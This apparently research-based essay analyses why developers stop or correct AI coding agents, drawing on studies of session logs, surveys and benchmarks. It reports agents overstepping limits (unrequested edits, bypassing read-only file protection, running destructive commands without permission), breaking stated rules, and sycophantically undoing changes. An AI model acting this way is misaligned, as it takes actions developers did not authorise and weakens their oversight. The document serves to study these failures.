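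Some changes to a task are a normal part of development. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares three ways of delegating the same task. The simulated user gives all the requirements at the start, adds them in stages, or adds them in stages and also reports problems with the delivered software. All three versions start from the same code and end with the same requirements and checks. In this design, a new requirement is normal input, and only the problem reports indicate that something went wrong.

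Some cases would remain ambiguous even with perfect labeling, because people often discover their preferences by watching the agent violate them. Participants in the study by Guo and colleagues asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and realized they cared about the brand only when the agent was about to choose the wrong one. The researchers classified this as a mismatch with the user's preferences, but it could also be called a changed requirement, an incomplete request or a question the agent should have asked. Anthropic's classifier could reasonably have put a similar case under missing context (32%) or changed requirements (5%), so the split between those two categories is imprecise.

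### A rule for when to stop

A simple model shows why such different reasons can lead to the same keypress. It is an illustration, and nobody has shown that developers calculate this way. Let $p$ be the chance that the run is off course, $w$ the loss that the developer avoids by stopping a bad run, and $c$ the cost of stopping a good one. The developer should stop when

$$p \cdot w > (1-p) \cdot c, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{c}{w+c}$$

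Suppose a bad run would waste 20 minutes and stopping a good one would waste 5. The threshold is then $5/(20+5) = 0.2$. The developer should stop the agent once the chance that it is off course exceeds one in five, even though a run at that threshold is still more likely to be good than bad.

The rule is a special case of one that Eric Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and decided whether to open the calendar and draft an appointment. The program could act or not act, and the user either had the goal of scheduling something or did not, which gives four outcomes. Each has a utility $u$, where $A$ stands for acting and $G$ for the user having the goal. Acting and not acting have the same expected value at the threshold

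$$p^{*} = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

In Horvitz's paper the software makes the decision. The formula also applies to a developer if $A$ means stopping the agent and $G$ means that the run is off course. Then $u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)$ is $w$, $u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)$ is $c$, and the formula becomes $c/(w+c)$.

Each reason in the classification changes at least one of the terms. The numbers below are invented and start from $w = 20$ and $c = 5$.

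| Reason | What changes | Example | Threshold for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task or wrong approach | $p$ rises | The agent opens the wrong module, and $p$ goes from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| More changed than requested | $p$ and $w$ rise | Extra files bring the cleanup to 45 minutes | 0.1 |
| Protected files or risky command | $w$ rises sharply | Lost data would take ten hours to restore | 0.008 |
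| Slow or hanging | $c$ falls, and $p$ may rise | A good run has produced so little that stopping costs 1 minute | 0.05 |
| Enough help, or next step by hand | $c$ falls to zero or below | The rest of the run has no value to the developer | 0 |
| Changed requirements | $p$ rises to nearly 1 | The agent is working towards a goal that the developer has dropped | 0.2 |

Faulty code and false reports mostly affect the next turn, which the developer may begin with a higher estimate of $p$.

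An interruption shows only that the developer thought $p$ was above the threshold, and the threshold varies widely. If a developer stops a run over an unrequested redesign, the agent has probably gone wrong. But it is sensible to stop a command that might delete a production database even if it has a 99% chance of being harmless. An agent that rarely makes dangerous mistakes could therefore have a log full of such stops.

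Product design also affects $w$ and $c$. A checkpoint that restores edited files reduces $w$ for a bad edit, though not for a deleted remote database. Keeping the conversation and completed edits after an interruption reduces $c$, because the agent can pick up where it left off. Horvitz recommended making automated services easy to terminate because a system that has to guess what the user wants will sometimes guess wrong. Making an agent easier to stop also lowers the threshold, so developers may interrupt it more often even if it behaves exactly as before.

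Horvitz added the option of asking the user before acting. Asking is usually better than an unwanted action but worse than going straight to a wanted one, so it is the best choice at intermediate probabilities. A developer can similarly look at the changes so far before deciding. If looking takes one minute and always reveals whether the run is off course, it beats letting the run continue when $20p > 1$, and it beats stopping immediately when $5(1-p) > 1$. With these numbers, the developer should look first when $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.8. The calculation assumes that the agent does no further harm during that minute. This is reasonable while the agent edits a local file, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the developer has read it.

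## Misunderstood requests and wrong approaches

A developer may have good reason to stop a coding agent even when its code runs. Suppose she asks for a faster search page. The agent *misreads her intent* if it makes the page load faster when she meant the search itself. It makes a *wrong diagnosis* if it knows she means the search but attributes the delay to the database when an outside service causes it. It takes a *wrong approach* if it correctly traces the delay to the database but then reuses old search results when the site needs current ones. She may press Esc in all three cases, but she then has to explain what she meant in the first, supply a fact about the system in the second, and name a better method in the third.

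Existing data only partly separate misunderstood requests from wrong approaches. Tang and colleagues have categories for misread intent and wrong diagnosis but none for a wrong approach. The survey by Wu and colleagues groups wrong approaches with overcomplicated ones.

### Misread intent

In one logged session, a developer building a page of trending memes asked the agent whether they could paginate it. The agent agreed, but built infinite scroll, which loads more memes as the reader moves down the page, and called it pagination. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that the scrolling made manual navigation unnecessary. The developer had apparently expected page numbers or a "next" button but had never mentioned either. The code may have worked as the agent intended, but the misunderstanding led to a confused exchange and more work on the scrolling.

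According to Tang and colleagues, the agent rarely misunderstands a request completely. It usually turns a loose request into something specific and plausible that the developer didn't want. Their LLM judge attributed 44.10% of misread intents to an underspecified request, meaning one that left out something important, such as how a feature should behave or how far a change should reach. These roughly 1,900 episodes make up about three-quarters of all the episodes the judge attributed to underspecified requests.

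Other misreadings have little to do with missing detail. One developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The question was complete, but the agent took it as a complaint and changed the document to a 4:3 shape, supposedly to make the slides portrait. In the next message, the developer asked for the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape.

In the pagination session, the developer left out a detail and the agent filled it in without checking, so both contributed. The 44.10% therefore doesn't measure the developers' share of the blame. It is also approximate, because cause is one of the labels the judge assigned least accurately.

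Developers often discover what they left out of a request by seeing the result. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on tasks from their own projects. One, a frontend developer, said most corrections were needed because the developer had failed to communicate something. Real bugs were separate, and the agent usually fixed them once it was told about them.

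In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they had already contributed to. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so its success rates are mainly of historical interest. The developers included their own knowledge of the project, such as its conventions, in 49% of prompts asking for new code and 65% of prompts asking for revisions to code. They succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they supplied such knowledge at some point, but on only two of the seven where they did not. The second group is very small, and the issues may have differed in difficulty.

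Developers would struggle to put all of this knowledge into the first message, because they may know hundreds of facts about a project and can't easily tell which ones the agent will need.

### Wrong diagnosis

A developer deploying a website through the hosting service Netlify pasted in an error report. A code checker had found an unused variable in the file `FareEstimator.js`, and the build treated such warnings as errors. The agent replied that the file did not exist in the current project and blamed outdated Netlify settings, which pointed the developer towards clearing caches and creating placeholder files. Another build then failed with the same errors in the same files.

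Unlike the request for pagination, this one left little to interpret, because the error report gave the file and line. The agent was wrong about the project, so better wording would probably not have helped, though a search for the file might have.

The judge attributed 41.01% of wrong diagnoses to premature action, in which the agent settles on a plausible explanation before gathering enough information and proceeds as if the explanation were confirmed. In the Netlify case, the judge marked the cause as impossible to determine, presumably because the log did not show what the agent had checked before it answered.

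Acting too early also causes problems other than wrong diagnoses. Based on the published shares, the judge found premature action in about 1,790 episodes, fewer than half of which involved a wrong diagnosis. In one of the others, a developer asked for more thorough tests of a function that interprets years. The agent assumed a rule that the function did not follow, and wrote a test that failed because it expected 1961 where the function returned 1936.

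An agent can also stick to a wrong diagnosis after several corrections. In a session that Baumann and colleagues published as an example of failure, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections from the developer. It never checked its assumption about which setting mattered, and the session received a success score of 10 out of 100. A developer who writes something like "it still looks wrong" rejects the result but not the agent's diagnosis, so the agent may try another value for the same setting.

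One of the Microsoft developers warned that repeatedly asking the agent for fixes can take the work further in the wrong direction, and thought it better to explain the task in more detail or go back to an earlier point. Another participant lost confidence in the agent because it would undo a change as soon as anyone called it wrong, which made it hard to tell whether the agent had found an error or was merely agreeing.

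Wrong diagnoses fell as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The decline was clear in code editors but not statistically significant in command-line sessions. The share of misread intents also fell in the combined data, but not within either kind of product. The overall decline probably occurred because command-line sessions, where misread intent is less common, made up more of the later data. These trends are some evidence that agents have improved more at understanding code than at understanding requests. However, episodes also became less frequent relative to the number of turns, so agents may have improved at both.

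### Wrong approach

With a wrong approach, the developer and the agent agree on the goal and the facts, but the developer objects to the method. In one example from *SWE-chat*, the developer pointed out that the agent had overlooked a field that an existing API already provided, and that one message was enough to redirect the work. Much more effort was lost in another session, where the developer reverted work the agent had already committed and asked for a completely different approach.

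Some developers try to prevent this by specifying the method in advance. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents from May to August 2026. Developers there described giving the agent architecture diagrams, examples of the finished feature in use, or pseudocode (a rough outline of a program in ordinary language) to fill in. The developer who wrote pseudocode wanted the agent to build only what the pseudocode described, and wanted to know how the codebase was designed. These methods require the developer to work out much of the solution first, which reduces the benefit of delegating it.

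Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the log whether the agent misread the request or chose a wrong approach. In a session that Baumann and colleagues use to illustrate interruptions, the developer asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent started running installation commands instead. The developer stopped it and sent the same request again, word for word.

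The agent may have misunderstood the task, or it may have planned to test the installation steps before describing them, which would have been a slow but defensible way to write a README. The developer evidently thought the original wording was clear. Repeating it told the agent that the developer didn't want an installation at that moment, but not which explanation was correct.

### How developers notice

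To catch a mistake early, a developer first has to be watching the agent. The developers Park and colleagues observed alternated between watching it and doing something else. A frontend developer with 26 years of experience followed the agent's reasoning to look for errors that were easy to spot. A backend developer switched between reading and other work, and stopped the agent if something seemed "really off". Others planned their next task while they waited, and one watched YouTube.

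Developers who watched the agent work sometimes sent it a message without stopping it. If they saw a fundamental problem, they stopped the run and returned to planning. Stopping makes sense when the agent has misread the request, because correcting one step helps little if the agent is building the wrong feature. Developers who weren't watching found the same problem only after the agent had finished.

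The Microsoft developers watched more closely, following the agent live for 84% of their prompts, but they stopped it for only 11%. Most of them had never used such an agent before, and Kumar and colleagues were observing them, so people who use agents every day probably watch less.

Participants stopped longer runs more often, interrupting 39% of responses in which the agent took more than three actions and 9% of the others. With an overall rate of 11%, these figures imply that only about 18 of the 269 responses were in the longer group, so the 39% represents about seven stops. Longer runs give the agent more chances to make a mistake and the developer more time to react. Some participants also said they stopped the agent because they had lost track of what it was changing.

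Developers did not always interrupt the agent when they noticed a problem. One participant saw that a test run was taking unusually long and knew from experience with the project that the tests must be failing, but left the agent running and worked on the issue by hand until the agent reached the same conclusion. Another thought the agent had stopped doing anything useful but let it finish for fear that something would break. Interruption rates do not include either case.

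Most checking seems to happen after the run. Park and colleagues marked 366 passages in Reddit threads about reviewing finished work and 73 about monitoring the agent. They selected threads with many passages about supervision, so the counts reflect what people discuss rather than how they spend their time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers said they compare the output with the requirements, 56% inspect the changes line by line or file by file, 53% try to understand the approach, and 38% rely on automated tests.

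These checks catch different mistakes. Comparing the output with the requirements can expose a misreading, but only if someone wrote the relevant requirement down. Understanding the approach can reveal a poor method that produces the correct result. Tests are good at showing that a bug remains after a wrong diagnosis, but they are weak evidence that the agent built what the developer wanted. For example, a test that scrolls down the meme page and checks that more memes appear would pass even though the page has no "next" button.

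Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they had difficulty reviewing agent-written code. Some responded by treating test results as guarantees that the code was correct. The interviews also covered ways to prevent mistakes, such as setting limits beforehand and planning with the agent.

One participant in the study by Park and colleagues checked how many tests had passed and then tried the feature by hand, to avoid relying on tests alone. Another said that a plan can't contain all of a developer's intentions. The agent compresses some and guesses at others, and the developer sees the difference only when reviewing the result.

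When the Microsoft developers found a problem, they usually asked for a revision. Of their prompts for code changes, 52% were requests to refine the agent's earlier work. They rejected the agent's changes outright only 10% of the time and went back to an earlier point in the conversation in 15% of issues. A misread request can therefore lead to a long series of revisions without any interruption or rollback.

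### Interruptions at plan approval

Plan mode gives developers a chance to catch all of these failures before the agent edits any code. In *SWE-chat*, the call that submits a plan accounts for 0.1% of tool calls but 14.7% of interruptions. This difference is a poor measure of dissatisfaction with plans, because the call stays open while the developer reads, whereas many other calls finish before anyone could react.

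A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If developers interrupted at random moments, each type of call would receive interruptions in proportion to the time it stayed open. For a call that makes up a fraction $x$ of all calls and stays open $k$ times as long as the others, that share would be

$$\frac{kx}{kx + (1-x)}$$

There were 2,966 plan submissions among almost two million calls, so $x$ is about 0.0015. The share reaches 14.7% when $k$ is about 115, which means developers would need to spend just under four minutes on each plan if other calls took two seconds on average. The two-second average is an assumption, and developers do not interrupt at random, but the calculation shows that 0.1% is the wrong baseline.

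Many of these interruptions may also be ordinary rejections of a plan. Baumann and colleagues do not report whether the log's standard interruption line also appears when a developer rejects a plan. But the agent does no work while it waits for approval, so the developer can only interrupt the approval request. The main alternative is that the developer approved the plan and then stopped the agent before its next tool call.

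The published totals allow an estimate of how often this happened. If Claude Code accounts for the same share of the 229,000 developer messages as of the sessions (69%), if 4.5% of its turns ended in an interruption, and if 14.7% of those came at a plan, then the fraction of submitted plans that ended in an interruption is

$$\frac{229{,}000 \times 0.69 \times 0.045 \times 0.147}{2{,}966} \approx 0.35$$

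About one in three submitted plans would then have ended this way. The true fraction could be quite different, because Claude Code's share of messages may not match its share of sessions. But a rate near one in three is much easier to explain if the log records rejected plans as interruptions than if developers were making emergency stops.

It would also fit how developers describe planning. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues described revising a plan with the agent repeatedly until it was satisfactory, and starting the work only then. If each round ends with a rejected plan, a careful developer could add several interruptions to the log before the agent writes any code.

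Excluding interruptions at plan approval would lower the Claude Code interruption rate in *SWE-chat* from 4.5% to about 3.8% of turns. The interruption marker does not include a reason, so the reason for each rejection would have to come from the developer's next message.

### Do agents ask often enough?

An agent that is unsure what the developer wants can ask before it acts. Two of the main data sources differ on how often Claude Code does this. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude asks for clarification more often as tasks become more complex, with more than twice the rate on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that it asks more often than people interrupt it. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code asked in only 3.0 to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while developers interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that their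 rate of questions was so much lower than Anthropic's.

The disagreement must come mainly from how often Claude asked questions, or from what each team counted as a question. Interruption rates do not explain it, because the rate in *SWE-chat* is, if anything, lower than Anthropic's.

A change in Claude over time is an unlikely explanation. The rate of questions stayed fairly stable throughout the *SWE-chat* data, which run from January to September 2026 and overlap slightly with Anthropic's. If a later version of the product had sharply reduced the number of questions, the rate should have dropped during that period.

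Differences in the tasks are a more plausible explanation. In *SWE-chat*, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the developer wanted them to write code, but in 2.7% when the developer wanted an explanation or tests. Turns in *SWE-chat* are also shorter than in Anthropic's data, which may mean that the tasks were simpler. Anthropic found that questions increase faster than interruptions as tasks get harder, so easier tasks would produce relatively few questions. But developers in *SWE-chat* also interrupted more often when the agent was writing code, so a different mix of tasks would not necessarily change whether questions or interruptions are more common.

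The definition of a question probably matters more. Baumann and colleagues give, as an example of a clarifying question, a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool Claude uses to show the developer a question and a set of options. Their data contain 8,601 such calls, enough to account for the 3% of turns if some turns contained more than one. A count of these calls would miss any question that Claude wrote at the end of its reply.

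Anthropic used Claude to analyse why it had stopped. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to request credentials or access (12%) or to get approval before acting (11%). If Anthropic counted all of these stops in its comparison with interruptions, only a small part of the total concerned unclear requests. Counts could vary widely depending on what qualifies as a question. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the agent suggested a next step in 62% of its responses, and a broad definition could include many of those.

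Plan approval alone could explain the disagreement. When Claude submits a plan, it stops for the developer's decision, and Anthropic's method may count this as Claude asking. If the developer then rejects the plan, *SWE-chat* may count the same event as an interruption. Anthropic acknowledges that plan mode might affect its results but does not estimate by how much.

Under the earlier assumptions about the size of the Claude Code data, the 2,966 plan submissions would come to about 1.9% of Claude Code turns. Counting them as questions would raise the question rate from about 3.1% to 5%, while removing plan rejections from the interruptions would lower the interruption rate to 3.8%. Claude would then stop to consult developers more often than they interrupted it, as Anthropic found. The order would also reverse if Claude Code accounted for every message in the dataset, with rates of about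 4.4% and 3.8%. The combined total is somewhat too high because some turns contain both a plan and a question, or more than one plan, but a small change in definition may still be enough to reverse the result.

*SWE-chat* therefore does not show that Claude leaves developers to catch its misunderstandings, and Anthropic's data does not show that it usually asks in time, because neither comparison measures whether Claude asked about the right things. An agent could ask permission for every minor edit and still build infinite scroll for someone who wanted page numbers. Anthropic also cautions that some questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

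### When developers want to be asked

Many developers would welcome more questions from their agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task were more likely to want questions about ambiguous instructions (66%, compared with 40% of the rest). Those misunderstandings may have led them to want these questions, or developers who watch their agents closely may be more likely to select both answers.

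Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, as well as requesting approval for individual actions. Permission prompts are a poor substitute for that confirmation. A developer who is asked to approve an edit to `memes.js` has no reason to suspect that the agent is about to build infinite scroll.

Some developers already have the agent question them before it starts work. Park and colleagues found a developer on Reddit who describes a feature and then uses a command called `/grill-me`, which makes the agent interview the developer until it understands the task. The developer answers all the questions in one sitting and can then leave the agent to run. The same questions would be more disruptive if the agent asked them one at a time over the next hour.

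Some developers do not want to be consulted. Tang and colleagues found sessions in which developers told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, but it kept asking. Answering questions also takes effort. In the survey, developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding to handle were somewhat more likely to say they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand. The correlation was weak ($\rho = 0.22$) and does not establish that the requests caused these approvals.

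The content of a question affects whether developers answer it. Participants in Kumar and colleagues' study replied to only 7% of the agent's suggestions for what to do next. Many of the suggestions were vague, and they often proposed moving on when the developer still wanted to fix the current change. Those that received replies were more specific, such as an offer to remove a particular piece of code and use an existing component instead. In the pagination session, the agent could usefully have asked whether the developer wanted numbered pages or continuous scrolling, but it would first have had to recognise that "paginate" could mean either.

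## Doing more than was asked and breaking stated limits

An agent can understand a request and still do too much. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a date format, and the agent fixes it but also renames several functions in the same file. This is a constraint violation if she had told the agent to leave the rest of the file alone, and scope overreach if she hadn't. Tang and colleagues found constraint violations in 38.33% of misalignment episodes, more than any other symptom, and overreach in 10.20%.

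### Questions taken as permission to edit

The developer in the previous section who asked why a slide was in landscape format wanted an explanation, but the agent edited the whole document. Tang and colleagues' judge labelled this episode both overreach and misread intent.

The two labels often go together because the limits of a request are part of its meaning. "Why is slide 2 landscape?" can be a question or a polite complaint. If the agent mistakes the question for a complaint, it misunderstands the developer and then makes an edit that nobody requested. In other cases the agent understands the task but does extra work, such as adding infrastructure that a small change does not need.

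Developers often ask agents to explain code, so agents have many chances to mistake a question for an instruction. Lim and Neo (2026) tested for this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, using 100 real Claude Code sessions from *SWE-chat*. They cut each session at a natural point and had a language model continue in the developer's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. All three continued the same sessions, so the difference probably comes from the models rather than the developers or their projects. Serious overreach was uncommon. Across this and two other scenarios, about seven in ten continuations received the lowest possible score for overeagerness.

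Developers do not object to every unrequested action. Tang and colleagues discarded candidate episodes in which the agent did something extra but the developer did not complain. Their published shares imply about 2,060 such candidates, compared with about 1,640 overreach episodes in the final data. Some developers may have welcomed the extra work, and others may not have noticed it.

### Overengineering

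An overengineered solution is more elaborate than the problem requires. It might include settings nobody will change or checks for errors that cannot occur. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered overengineering, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

Overengineering can fall into several of the categories above. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a developer explicitly asked for minimal code, but the agent added checks for unusual cases in data that the program had already validated. That was a constraint violation, but the same script could have counted as misread intent if the developer had not said how detailed the code should be.

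Agents' changes are larger than developers' changes, but much of the difference is tests. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in the command-line version of Copilot. They divided each set of changes into blocks, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

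On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally solved the task. Of the extra edits, 61% were to test files, 21% to program code and 13% to documentation. About 11% of the code blocks in an average agent solution were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' solutions. Under a stricter check of the program's behaviour, agents had the larger share of unneeded blocks, but that check uses the developer's solution as its standard, which favours the developers. In a second benchmark, with longer tasks that add features, 58% of the extra edits were to program code, and about a fifth of the code blocks were unneeded in both the agents' and the developers' solutions.

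These results are consistent with the survey. Developers have to review tests and documentation as well as code, and 55% of survey respondents found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Unneeded code can also change the program's behaviour. When Goel and colleagues ran additional checks on the unneeded blocks from SWE-bench Verified, 89% of the blocks did so, for example by hiding an error on inputs that the tests did not cover.

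Agents wrote 83% of this unneeded code while making the fix itself and only about 4% while exploring or debugging, so removing leftover debugging code would not help much. When asked to audit their own changes, agents found about 36% of the unneeded code, but about a third of what they flagged was needed.

Agents look worse in a benchmark that counts every unrequested file as a fault. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports unrequested draft or test files in up to 10.33% of coding tasks and up to 79% of system tasks, and unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59.33% of coding tasks. These are the worst results, so a typical agent may do much better. The agents rarely changed a public interface, the part of the code that other programs rely on. Some developers may also welcome an extra test file rather than see it as a fault.

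### Broken rules and default habits

Tang and colleagues describe a session in which a developer wanted a minimal SQL change to let one database column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. The change usually takes one statement, whereas a migration workflow typically includes scripts for applying the change to every copy of the database and reversing it later. Many teams would prefer the migration, but this developer had limited the task to the minimal change.

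Agents also broke developers' rules about how to work. Even after repeated complaints, they did not reuse an existing to-do list or wait for explicit approval before marking tasks as done. In the most serious cases, agents ran destructive commands without permission.

The judge attributed 73.68% of constraint violations to "instruction-following failure", a label it uses when an agent has not followed a clear instruction and the log does not show why. For most violations, the stated cause therefore does little more than restate the violation. In 66.99% of overreach episodes, the judge concluded that the agent knew what the developer wanted and chose to do more, which also explains little.

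A more informative cause is "default-driven override", in which the agent follows its habits or general good practice instead of the developer's stated preference. The judge found it in 4.91% of constraint violations, or about 300 episodes. Some agents refused to use an available language model, apparently because their knowledge was out of date. Another declined to take a screenshot even though its browser tool could take one.

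Defaults probably matter more than the 4.91% suggests, because session logs can't show what an agent would have done without a rule. An experiment can test this. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks and scored each rule separately. To identify rules that opposed the models' habits, they observed what the models did without each rule, or used existing labels where they lacked that evidence.

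All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed their defaults. On average, their accuracy on these rules was 5.8 percentage points below their overall accuracy. But the overall figure includes the same rules, so it understates the difference. If $w$ is the share of verdicts that concern rules opposing the defaults, then

$$A_{other} - A_{opposing} = \frac{A_{all} - A_{opposing}}{1-w}$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy on that group of rules. With $w$ at about 0.52, the difference is about 12 points. The models followed roughly 72% of the rules that opposed their habits and 84% of the others.

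The exact levels are uncertain because an LLM judge took part in 87% of the verdicts, and in an earlier check it agreed with human labels only 69% of the time. However, the pattern was stronger among rules that scripts could check without a judge. A developer who sees an agent follow ten rules may therefore have learned little if the agent would have behaved that way anyway.

### Editors and command-line tools

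Constraint violations make up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions than in code editors. This does not mean that agents break rules more often on the command line, because editor sessions have far more episodes per turn. Multiplying each symptom's share by the number of episodes per turn changes the comparison.

| Symptom | Editors: share of episodes | Command line: share of episodes | Editors: estimated episodes per 100 turns | Command line: estimated episodes per 100 turns |
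|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 32.26% | 49.49% | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Scope overreach | 11.50% | 7.80% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Faulty code | 22.89% | 8.49% | 3.0 | 0.4 |

The estimates are rough because they assume that long and short sessions have the same mix of symptoms. Still, they suggest that developers complain about broken rules less often per turn on the command line than in editors. Broken rules make up a larger share of command-line complaints because complaints about overreach and faulty code drop even more.

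Neither comparison shows that moving an agent from an editor to a terminal would change its behaviour. Claude Code accounts for about four-fifths of the command-line sessions. About 70% of the editor sessions have no agent recorded, and most of the rest come from Cursor. The tasks probably differ too. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research that describes editor use as close collaboration and command-line use as broader delegation. A command-line turn may therefore involve more work, which makes rates per turn hard to compare.

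Developers may also state more rules when they delegate more, which gives the agent more rules to break. Command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five developer messages compared with three, so the agent has more time to lose track of an early instruction. These sessions also come mostly from later months, when constraint violations made up a growing share of episodes in both settings.

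Tang and colleagues showed that combining two datasets does not explain the whole gap. Within the SpecStory data alone, constraint violations accounted for 44.75% of command-line episodes, compared with 32.26% in editors. To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks and rules in both the command line and an editor.

How well a model follows rules can depend on the command-line tool it runs in. In *MTAC-IFBench*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in both Claude Code and OpenCode. The models generally followed more rules in Claude Code. The best of them, GLM-5.2, followed 80.4% of the rules in Claude Code and 76.8% in OpenCode.

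### How developers set limits

Experienced developers often limit an agent by giving it only a small part of the work at a time. Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025 for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). Eight of the 13 said agents might do more than requested, such as creating extra files, rewriting entire sections of code or installing unneeded packages.

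One developer described a whole feature in three steps and then told the agent to "do just step 1". Two others had plans of about 70 steps but never had the agent carry out more than six at once. The median was 1.8 steps per message. Working in small steps limits how far the agent can go before the developer checks the result, but it adds more turns to supervise. Naming the exact files and variables involved, as one survey respondent did, also helps keep changes small.

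Developers write standing rules for limits that apply to every task. Eighteen survey respondents and three of the 13 observed developers mentioned using them. Some rules described the project's requirements, some gave general guidance and others corrected the agent's habits. These rules can go in a project file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.

An approved plan also sets a limit, though a less explicit one, because the developer agreed only to the work in the plan, even if the agent wrote it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much were more likely to want a check-in when it departed from the original plan (59%, compared with 34% of other respondents). The association is modest, and bad experiences may not be the reason for it.

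Stating the scope in the request appears to greatly reduce out-of-scope actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built 500 scenarios with harmless tasks that an agent could complete without touching anything else. They wrote each scenario with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of this and other research.

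Qu and colleagues see this as a flaw in benchmarks that state the scope, because the agent can follow the wording without working out the limits itself. The result is encouraging for developers, since a sentence about scope may prevent much of the overreach. But it also suggests that agents are less reliable when they have to infer limits that a colleague might consider obvious, and developers cannot list every such limit in each request.

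### Keeping rules over a long session

Agents follow fewer rules as a session continues. Wen and colleagues tested 11 models in Claude Code on 100 projects, each of which grew over about seven turns. Every turn came with about 13 rules on matters such as naming, file locations and testing.

| Model | Rules followed in turns 1–2 | Rules followed in turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% |
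| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% |

Several of the researchers work at Zhipu AI, which develops GLM, and newer models are now available. Turns nine and ten also come only from the longest projects, which may have been harder from the start. But all 11 models declined, and the differences between them suggest that stronger models decline less.

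Even GLM-5.2 followed every rule in only 12.7% of turns. An agent can score this low while following most of the rules, because a single violation means the turn doesn't count. If an agent has the same independent chance $p$ of following each of $n$ rules, its chance of following them all is $p^n$. With $p = 0.8$, this is 51% for three rules but only about 5% for 13. A developer with a long list of rules can therefore expect a violation in most turns, even from an agent that usually follows each one.

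Agents kept following rules in project files longer than rules in the developer's messages. They had the most trouble with rules that replaced an earlier one, probably because the old rule was still in the conversation. For example, if a developer asks for tabs and later for spaces, and the agent goes back to tabs, she would reasonably call this a constraint violation, even though the agent is following her earlier instruction.

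A project file does not reliably settle such conflicts. In a separate experiment, Huang, Que and colleagues gave nine older models contradictory rules in different places. Rules in project files and in the user's messages ranked equally on average, so a developer cannot count on either to override the other. The experiment used only four pairs of conflicting rules, and the ranking varied between models.

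An explicit prohibition in a project file can still be very effective. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent had to edit a read-only file. Without a written rule, all three models sometimes bypassed the protection. After the researchers prohibited this in CLAUDE.md, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 continued in some sessions.

Agents can also lose track of what the software is supposed to do. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 projects whose requirements developed over several rounds. By the fifth round, the overall pass rate was less than half that of the first. The stronger agents got further before failing, but then lost track of the specification or broke features that had worked.

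Most agents scored 22 to 40 percentage points higher when they started a round from a correct version of the earlier work. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since the multi-round score stops at the first round an agent fails. But the gap also fits how participants in Huang, Reyna and colleagues' study worked. They handed over a step or two and checked the result before the agent built on it.

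## Destructive and unauthorised commands

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 62% of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents running unsafe commands, but only 34% gave a risky command as a reason for stepping in, and the list of reasons from Anthropic does not mention such commands. A developer can interrupt a dangerous command only if the agent attempts one, nothing blocks it beforehand, and it runs long enough for the developer to react. The expected number of such interruptions is therefore

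$$I = N(1-b)s$$

where $N$ is the number of dangerous commands that agents attempt, $b$ is the share that a permission prompt or an automated check blocks, and $s$ is the share of the rest that developers stop in time. The evidence is strongest that $N$ is low. A low $s$ explains why nobody stopped the best-known deletions. Developers approve nearly all permission prompts, often without reading them closely, so $b$ is probably low when people do the checking. Automated checks seem to raise it considerably.

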